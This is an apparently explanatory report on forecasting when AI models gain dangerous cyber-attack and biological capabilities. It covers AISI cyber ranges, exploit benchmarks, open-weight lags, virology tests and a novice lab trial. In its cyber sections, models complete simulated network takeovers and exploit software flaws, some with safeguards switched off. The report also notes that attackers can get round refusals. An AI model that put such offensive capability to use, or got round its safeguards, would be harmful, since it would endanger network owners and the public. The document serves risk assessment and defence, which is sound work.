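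Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on examples of one task, can make the signal appear sooner. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) tested this on school mathematics problems and the exam benchmark MMLU. Scores after fine-tuning still stayed flat and then rose, but the rise began in weaker models, and with more examples it began in even weaker ones. Snell and colleagues fitted a formula to this shift and used it to estimate where the rise would begin in models that had not been fine-tuned.

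Fine-tuning weak models on the dangerous task raises their scores from near zero to a level high enough to analyse. The results also serve as a warning about open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it in the same way. But the developer has to collect examples of the task and train a model to perform it. For a long cyber attack or a laboratory procedure, good examples may be scarce, and the resulting model would need protection.

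*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the most careful test of whether a capability can be predicted before it appears. It studies induction, in which a model sees a word come up again and predicts the word that followed it last time. Models first need a simpler component, an attention head that looks at the immediately preceding word. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting values and recorded when each formed this head and when it acquired the skill.

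The networks formed the head in almost the same order as they acquired the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head appeared a median of 975 training steps before the skill, or about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation, but its median warning was only 50 steps. Training loss therefore showed which networks would be early or late only when the skill was already arriving, so a signal can track an ability very closely and still come too late to forecast it.

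Howe then published the final forecasting rule before training new networks. The rule gave a 300-step window in which the skill should appear and was meant to be right 90% of the time. It was right for all 10 larger networks trained on different data and for 9 of 10 networks trained on a new artificial language.

Further experiments exposed two weaknesses. First, halving the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, more than doubled the interval between the head and the skill, so a forecast based on a fixed number of steps would have been wrong. Howe used a ratio instead, because the head had consistently appeared after about 84% of the time it took to acquire the skill. The new rule was right for all five networks in another blind test. Second, the head could appear without the skill. In a language where looking at the preceding word is useful for its own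 sake, all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction still formed the head. Also requiring an early sign of the skill in the network's behaviour eliminated these false alarms.

These results show that a jump can be predictable when researchers know what has to come before it. But they cover only one elementary skill in two-layer networks. The preregistration is in Howe's own code repository, and no outside body vouches for it. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for planning a cyber attack or troubleshooting a virus culture, and a leading developer trains one large model at a time, so it has no group of 30 to calibrate on. If the same ratio held for a large model that acquired a dangerous skill on day 100 of training, the developer would have only about 16 days' notice.

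## Cyber attack capability: the general score against cyber measures

In 2026 OpenAI declared that its models had reached two cyber thresholds, and government testers saw models complete simulated network attacks that no earlier model had completed. We can use these dates to check forecasts based on general scores and forecasts based on cyber tests, because Epoch AI's general index covers the same months as several sets of cyber tests. A handful of events in one year is too few to show which method is better, but enough to give a rough idea of how large the errors are.

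### The events to predict

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber on 5 February, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The company described this as a precaution in the model's system card. About seven months later, on 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

To predict the second date from the general index in February 2026, a forecaster would have needed to know which score corresponded to the Critical level, and nobody did. At 14 points a year, the index takes almost ten months to rise from the 155.6 of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, to GPT-6 Astra's 167. A forecaster who knew that the Critical level lay at 167 would therefore have predicted late November, nearly three months after the actual date. A guess of 162 would have given July 2026 and a guess of 172 April 2027, with no basis in the index for choosing between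 them.

An exercise from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a clearer event to predict, because a model either completes it or doesn't. The exercise, called "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It has 32 steps, from exploring a company network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

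AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and gave only to selected partners, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

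The first of these results was weaker evidence of a jump than the headlines suggested. Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts. If two equally able models had three finishes between them, the newer model would have all three about one time in ten. With six finishes, the chance that the newer model would have them all is about one in 185.

### A cyber index on the general scale

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how Epoch calculates the Cyber ECI, its separate index for cyber. Epoch adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general table and fits all the benchmarks jointly by least squares. It then keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber results alone. The result is on the same scale as the general score, so the two can be compared directly.

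This method can't show whether cyber ability is rising faster than other abilities over the long run. Suppose that in one year leading models gain 14 general points, while their results rise from 27% to 73% on a mathematics test and from 12% to 88% on a hacking test. On the S-curve, hacking has improved twice as fast. The joint fit therefore gives the hacking test a slope of 0.29 and the mathematics test a slope of 0.14. When Epoch then estimates the models' capabilities from each test's results, both domains show a gain of 14 points, because the steeper slope cancels out the faster improvement in hacking.

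A one-off jump still shows up in the cyber score, because a single model has little effect on a slope based on many models. If the next model scores 98% on the hacking test, its cyber score is almost 7 points higher, whether it comes out two or six months later.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the tests behind the index. Most of them measure whether a model can exploit a software flaw, usually one the testers have described to it. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in browser software, and ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in several kinds of program. The index also includes AISI's exercises, OpenAI's internal ranges and a set of 405 financial programs from Anthropic. Only one benchmark, from Microsoft, tests defence.

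Some of the inputs required judgement. ExploitGym estimates that 60% to 70% of the software flaws it includes allow complete success, so Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score. Epoch found that any ceiling of 50% or more gives similar results. Many of the scores come from developers' own reports, and Epoch read others off published charts.

On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and the financial programs. The general index rises about eight points in seven months.

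### The same model on the general index

Comparing this lead with the general index requires some guesswork because, according to Epoch, the early version of Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general one, so outsiders had to estimate it. The blog post *How good is Mythos?*, from May 2026, ran Epoch's public code on the benchmark results that Anthropic had published. It got 160.35, about one month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a faulty coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. Converting the score on Anthropic's own version of the index gave 161.

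Mythos Preview was therefore one or two months early in general capability and about seven months early in cyber. A forecaster who extended the cyber trend would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws in November rather than April. Knowing the model's general score in advance would have removed only a month or two of that error. The central estimates of the two leads are far apart, but their ranges overlap slightly, at three to four months, so it is just possible that the leads were equal.

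The critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cited a graph by Ramez Naam to argue that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on the general index. The estimates above support him. But he was arguing about whether the model was an important step towards broad superintelligence, and a model can be close to the general trend while its ability to attack computers comes half a year early.

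Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between the two in *Claude Mythos #3*. He saw no break in the trend after allowing for the time that had passed and for developers' renewed ability to build larger models, but he thought cyber capabilities had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". Both can be true because steadily rising capabilities can still cross a threshold.

One explanation for fast progress in cyber is that hacking improves as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, an index of the right broader abilities should predict hacking ability fairly well. Similar rates of progress in cyber and software tasks are consistent with this explanation. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and METR's data on software tasks gave a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. But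 a shared trend, like a correlation between benchmarks, is weak evidence of a common cause.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software than expected from their general scores. Hacking has more in common with software engineering than with mathematics, so a forecaster might have expected the next Claude to do better in cyber than its general score would suggest. How much better would still have been hard to guess from Anthropic's past models.

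The average number of steps completed on AISI's range fits the general score better than the number of finishes does. Mythos Preview's estimated general score is about 5 points higher than Opus 4.6's. An increase from half of the steps to 69% over those 5 points implies a slope of about 0.15, between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The average number of steps showed ordinary progress in April, even though the number of finishes rose from zero to three. Finishes can jump like this when an attack requires many steps in a row.

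The pattern did not last. By July, the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). With a slope of 0.15, a model would need a general score of about 169 to average that many steps, but the record was then 161. That eight-point gap is too large to ignore, although some of the tested models may have had no public general score.

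### Why early comparisons found no jump

In May, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of trend, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months. A month later, Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead. The post's calculation was sensible, but the test results it used had two weaknesses.

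Several of the published results came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model that Anthropic saved before training was complete. That copy was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. AISI concluded that large gains in capability don't always need a new model release. A developer that tests an early copy and then continues training may therefore use the wrong version to date the onset of a dangerous capability.

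The other weakness was saturation. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The post called these similar scores the strongest evidence against a large jump. But Epoch AI found that about 5% of the flaws had descriptions too vague to work from, and suspected that unclear instructions lowered the achievable score further. It concluded that CyberGym was essentially saturated, which means that even a much better model could hardly have scored much higher.

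ExploitBench and ExploitGym were not yet saturated, and their results showed the difference between the models once they were available. This makes specific markers harder to rely on. In April, a forecaster with a reasonable set of cyber tests could have concluded that Mythos Preview was on trend, because the tests that could separate it from its rivals were too new.

Epoch's estimate may also change, because a few benchmarks account for most of the lead. The interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the jump could have been modest or enormous.

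### The cyber time horizon

AISI's cyber version of METR's time horizon uses self-contained tasks that require models to find and exploit weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

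Growing from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at the November pace and 23 months at the February pace. The revision alone would have made a government that planned around the November estimate bring its date forward by sixteen months, only three months after making the plan. Even the February estimate was soon too slow.

AISI did not offer these trends as forecasts, and it describes the exponential curve as an imperfect fit to past results rather than a fixed law. Still, a forecaster who wants a date from a specific marker has little else to extrapolate. The cyber horizon measured something much closer to the danger than the general index did, but its trend was less reliable in these months. Mythos Preview arrived only a month or two ahead of the general index's trend.

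Part of the problem is that AISI's tasks were no longer hard enough. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt. These results give a lower bound on a model's time horizon but no useful upper bound. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Even so, the trend up to February did not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out any of them kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

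AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI keep tracking the trend, but the results understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

A separate study by Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and found that time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, as The Decoder reported. Raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased the horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate, so two testers using the same model with different token limits could disagree about the date of onset by most of a year.

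### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Even a cyber index combines separate abilities. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then exploit it. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a leap in exploiting known flaws, but much less clear evidence of a leap in finding new ones.

No unsaturated benchmark separately measures the ability to find flaws in source code, so Epoch looked at how many flaws companies disclosed. Across 21 notable organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave partner companies access to Mythos Preview to help them secure their own software.

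Anthropic also gave those partners up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them. In a later note on a July spike in disclosures, Epoch AI repeated that some of the increase probably came from greater interest in looking for flaws.

The partners' reports were enthusiastic. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Epoch cautions against treating these companies as neutral, since they received free credits.

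Two other cases suggest that the advance in discovery was smaller. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is limited evidence, because recognising a flaw that somebody else has pointed to is easier than finding it in a large program. Stronger evidence comes from curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already run several AI tools over it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was any better at finding problems than the earlier tools. However, a program checked so thoroughly may have few flaws left to find.

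Anthropic's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws gives a rough comparison. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for the later Claude Mythos 5. The test measures both abilities together, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from finding flaws.

Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms. That advantage can still matter a great deal, because people have to check every report. But the seven-month lead applies mainly to exploitation. Treating it as a lead in cyber attack as a whole would repeat, within one domain, the mistake of inferring a particular ability from a general score.

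### Open-weight models

Open-weight models provide another test of whether general scores predict cyber capability. Once such a model is released, nobody can withdraw it or monitor its use, so the time defenders have to prepare is roughly the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at four to eight months on general measures. The cyber lag was similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. It performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the self-contained tasks, and like Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, on the cyber ranges. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. Lyptus Research's figure of 5.7 months is similar.

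So the general lag was a fair guide to the cyber lag of a typical open model, but the lag can differ greatly between tasks. On the self-contained tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when it was new. AISI couldn't tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

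Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July, lagged American models by different amounts on different cyber measures. UK AISI and CAISI found that it averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", just above Opus 4.6's average from five months earlier. It finished once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. On ExploitBench, however, it achieved the most serious outcome on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, might explain this gap.

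The joint report also gives Kimi K3 an aggregate score for cyber alone. CAISI calculates this score from results on individual tasks, as Ho and colleagues had recommended for the general index. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success at a task to 91%. Kimi K3's score was based only on ExploitBench, and its interval was wider than those of the other models. Like a general score, a cyber score is weaker when most of the results are missing.

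Differences in price further complicate the comparison. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help only if each has some chance of success, which may not be true of a model that stalls in the same place every time.

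AISI warns that these lags don't predict when open models will match the jumps of April 2026. Adding four to seven months to the release date of Mythos Preview gives August to November 2026. Kimi K3's single finish came earlier, in July, but its failure on the hardest part of ExploitBench suggests that open models would take longer to match Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws.

### The Astra models

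GPT-6 Astra brought another jump in September. The security company Irregular tested the model with OpenAI, using Irregular's set of 226 challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitBench had been essential for detecting one jump in capability and still separated the best models in June, but it had reached its ceiling by the next jump. The leading American models averaged about 76% on it in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 100% in September. That perfect score may not mean complete mastery. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 39% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws. The new version may simply be harder, or the model's training data may have included some of the old flaws.

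AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route deliberately left open. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

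GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference from the older model. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

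The forecasters knew the test better than anyone and had years of results from earlier models, but their forecast still failed. It failed earlier than the announcement suggests, because GPT-6 Astra already had the ability and had been available to selected customers since 3 September, about three months before AISI published the result. The best general score had risen faster than usual that summer, but AISI could not have predicted from that rise that its new range would go from unsolved to fully solved.

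The models succeeded in easier conditions than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error gave them too much access to internal systems at the start, although they still had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real attack: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, automated protection was running but no security team was watching, and the network was small and had no real users. However, AISI expects that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

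Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up and urged organisations to reassess their risks. He cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI's next version of the range will have separate starting points inside and outside the network, which should show more clearly how much the accidental head start helped.

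## Biology: knowledge scores and real help to novices

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated network. They can't test a biological weapon that way, so they mostly ask models questions about laboratory work. Scores on these questions have risen along with the general score, and on some of the tests the best models now outscore every expert who took them. It is much less clear whether these models help an untrained person do the laboratory work. In biology, the least certain step in the forecast is therefore the last one, from test results to real ability to cause harm.

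### What the tests measure

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined how eight AI developers test for biological risk. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common benchmarks were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on it closely follow general capability. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because WMDP was mainly meant as a tool for research on removing such knowledge from models. LAB-Bench tests whether a model would be a useful assistant in ordinary biology research. In one part of it, ProtocolQA, the model must find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA scores may reveal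 little about danger, since an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

The VCT comes closer to practical work. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, describes how it built the test. Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other virologists reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322. These cover methods that could be used for good or harm, but not the most hazardous material.

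The WMDP and ProtocolQA figures in this table come from AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published with the first VCT results.

| Test | What it asks for | Human experts | Leading model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | 60% | 87% (o1) |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in a written procedure | 79% | 78% (o3) |
| VCT | Advice on a failed or puzzling experiment | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) |

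The experts averaged 22.1% on VCT questions that SecureBio matched to each virologist's specialism, and o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on those questions. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse at finding that consensus than SecureBio had expected, so their low scores don't mean that they are bad at virology. A model trained on the writing of a whole field has an advantage over a single expert here.

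### Virology scores and the general index

The next table shows how VCT scores have changed. The scores for o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks the benchmark, and the most recent score comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | Released | VCT score | Experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
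| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | 100% |

o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 rank in the same order on the general index as on the VCT. Three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the stronger evidence from WMDP. In the last column, o1 does better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those percentages are less precise than the scores because each expert answered only a small set of questions.

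The best score in the table rose by ten percentage points in the fourteen months from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the record on the general index rose by 14 points. Virology scores show no jump like the ones in cyber in April and September 2026, but the test may be becoming less able to detect one. SecureBio noticed some questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and when a model is better than the people who wrote the key, it is hard to know whether the model or the key is wrong.

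### Experts' forecasts of the virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. Participants forecast when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, and most expected this after 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, it found that o3 had already matched the best team in April 2025, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late.

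The participants seem to have misjudged what models could already do, and for this marker a few measurements would have been more informative than expert opinion. SecureBio found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, but did not publish that result until fourteen months later. Anyone who had run the test in late 2024 would have found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored three quarters of individual virologists, and would hardly have expected the best team to stay ahead for another five years.

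The forecast mattered because the experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched the best team. They treated that as a distant possibility, but it happened within months of the survey. Whether the fivefold increase was reasonable depends on how much good answers to virology questions help someone in a laboratory.

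### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which measured uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

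The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models. Everyone received safety training and four hours of training in using AI, but no instruction in laboratory technique. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

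The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without models (6.6%). A difference of one person in groups of this size could easily be due to chance, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. Cell growing succeeded for 68.8% of people with models and 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely,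 with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The same statistical model gave 1.32 for the three core tasks together, so it would be wrong to cube the figure for one task.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks and that models would raise this to 40.4%. With the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the results make a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

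Hong and colleagues' results don't show how much models can help other people or help with a longer project. The participants' work was easier because they received materials and equipment, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and never had to combine the tasks into a single project. But an attacker might have more time, more motivation or some training in biology. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

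### Why good answers helped so little

Experts who write benchmark questions know which details matter and how to describe them, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and materials. Participants with models submitted their first orders for materials sooner, but their orders were correct about as often as those of participants without them.

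Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the group with models became less convinced that AI was helping, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. Two fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture to them, although most VCT questions include one.

Poor use of the models can't be the whole explanation, because people who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But it was clearly part of the problem in a study of computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).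 The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could offer.

The estimate for computer-based tasks is about three times the one for laboratory tasks, and the two intervals do not quite overlap. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different things with different models, but it suggests that test scores predict help with planning and analysis much better than help with physical work. If machines take over more of the physical work, the difference could shrink without any change in a model's general score.

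### The forecasts of the trial

Experts had underestimated the models on the virology test, but *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that they overestimated how much the models would help novices in the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known.

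| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though there were only 17 of them. The two surveys had different participants, but together they suggest that specialists underestimated both the models' test scores and the gap between a model scoring well and a beginner completing an experiment with its help.

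After learning the results, the participants expected 7% of people with models to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Even if they are right, a second trial of the same size would probably not show whether models help. At an 11% success rate, about eight of 77 people with models would finish, compared with five in the other group, and chance could easily produce that difference. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 650 people in each group.

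No newer laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on the 153-person trial for its evidence on laboratory work. The best model available to those participants was GPT-5, which became available partway through the trial and scores 17 points below the September 2026 record on the general index. The trial therefore doesn't show how much the newest models help in a laboratory.

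### Low scores and high scores

Ho and Berg argue that a model with a low score on these tests probably adds little danger, and that a high score is "highly ambiguous". Someone who can guide a beginner through a difficult experiment should be able to answer questions about it, but many people can answer such questions without being able to guide a beginner.

A developer can learn more from a model failing a test than from it passing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance its new model could help a novice make a weapon. A model with that ability would pass the test 95% of the time, and one without it would pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 28%. If the test were harder, so that harmless models passed only 10% of the time while dangerous ones still passed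 95% of the time, a pass would raise the chance to 70%.

A harder test here means one closer to the real task. The most convincing test would have novices make a harmless virus from start to finish, including finding the right procedure and setting up the laboratory. It would be slow and expensive, and people would still disagree about what success rate should cause alarm. Ho and Berg add that even laboratory trials can overstate the risk by providing equipment that an attacker would lack, or understate it by ending too soon.

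A low score is reassuring only if the model attempted the questions. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with earlier models that had refused many questions. One of them, Claude Opus 4, had refused more than half of a molecular biology test and over 90% of a test about especially dangerous viruses, but it did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, a developer that improves its safeguards can lower a capable model's score, even though an attacker who gets round the safeguards would still be able to use the model's full ability. Testers therefore need a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

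Sceptics also discount high scores because laboratory work requires equipment that is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed, and manual skill that nobody can learn from text. Ho and Berg accept that written tests largely miss both. But they point out that virologists don't generally treat manual skill as far more important than the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory. Someone with a year of training could get much more from a model than the trial's participants did, and no comparable laboratory trial has tested such people.

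### Waiting for proof

AI Frontiers gives the main argument against waiting for a trial to prove that models help. Before a developer can block dangerous requests, it has to decide what the model should refuse, collect examples, train filters with the help of experts, test them and add them to all its products. This can take months, during which hundreds of millions of people may have access to the model.

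Trials also take months. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial started work in late June 2025, and the results came out in mid-February 2026, almost eight months later. The general index rises about nine points in that time. Even if sponsors learn the result before the public does, a developer that starts building safeguards only after a positive trial will be protecting a model that has been out for most of a year.

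AI Frontiers overstates the risk when it claims that virology models already increase it by orders of magnitude. The claim assumes that a high VCT score means every user gains an expert's skill, and the later trial found nothing close to that. But the case for acting early requires only that a serious risk is plausible and that safeguards take time to build. Safeguards also mean more refusals for legitimate researchers, so AI Frontiers proposes giving vetted scientists access without the filters.

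### What the developers decided

Anthropic faced this choice in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its rules required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic applied the protections because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", without claiming that Claude Opus 4 could give such help. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, although they found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build a weapon.

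They were less satisfied with the published evidence. In one Anthropic trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the company treated a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group's score as the sign of significant additional risk. That group scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a participant could reach it.

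OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf, as High in biology. It too called this a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial. The small effect they measured gives some reason to think that Anthropic acted before the model could really do what the threshold describes. A forecaster could take any of several events as the onset:

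| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| A model beats the median virologist on the VCT | February 2024 |
| A model matches the best team of virologists | April 2025 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI add safeguards as a precaution | May and July 2025 |
| A model beats every virologist tested | By April 2026 |
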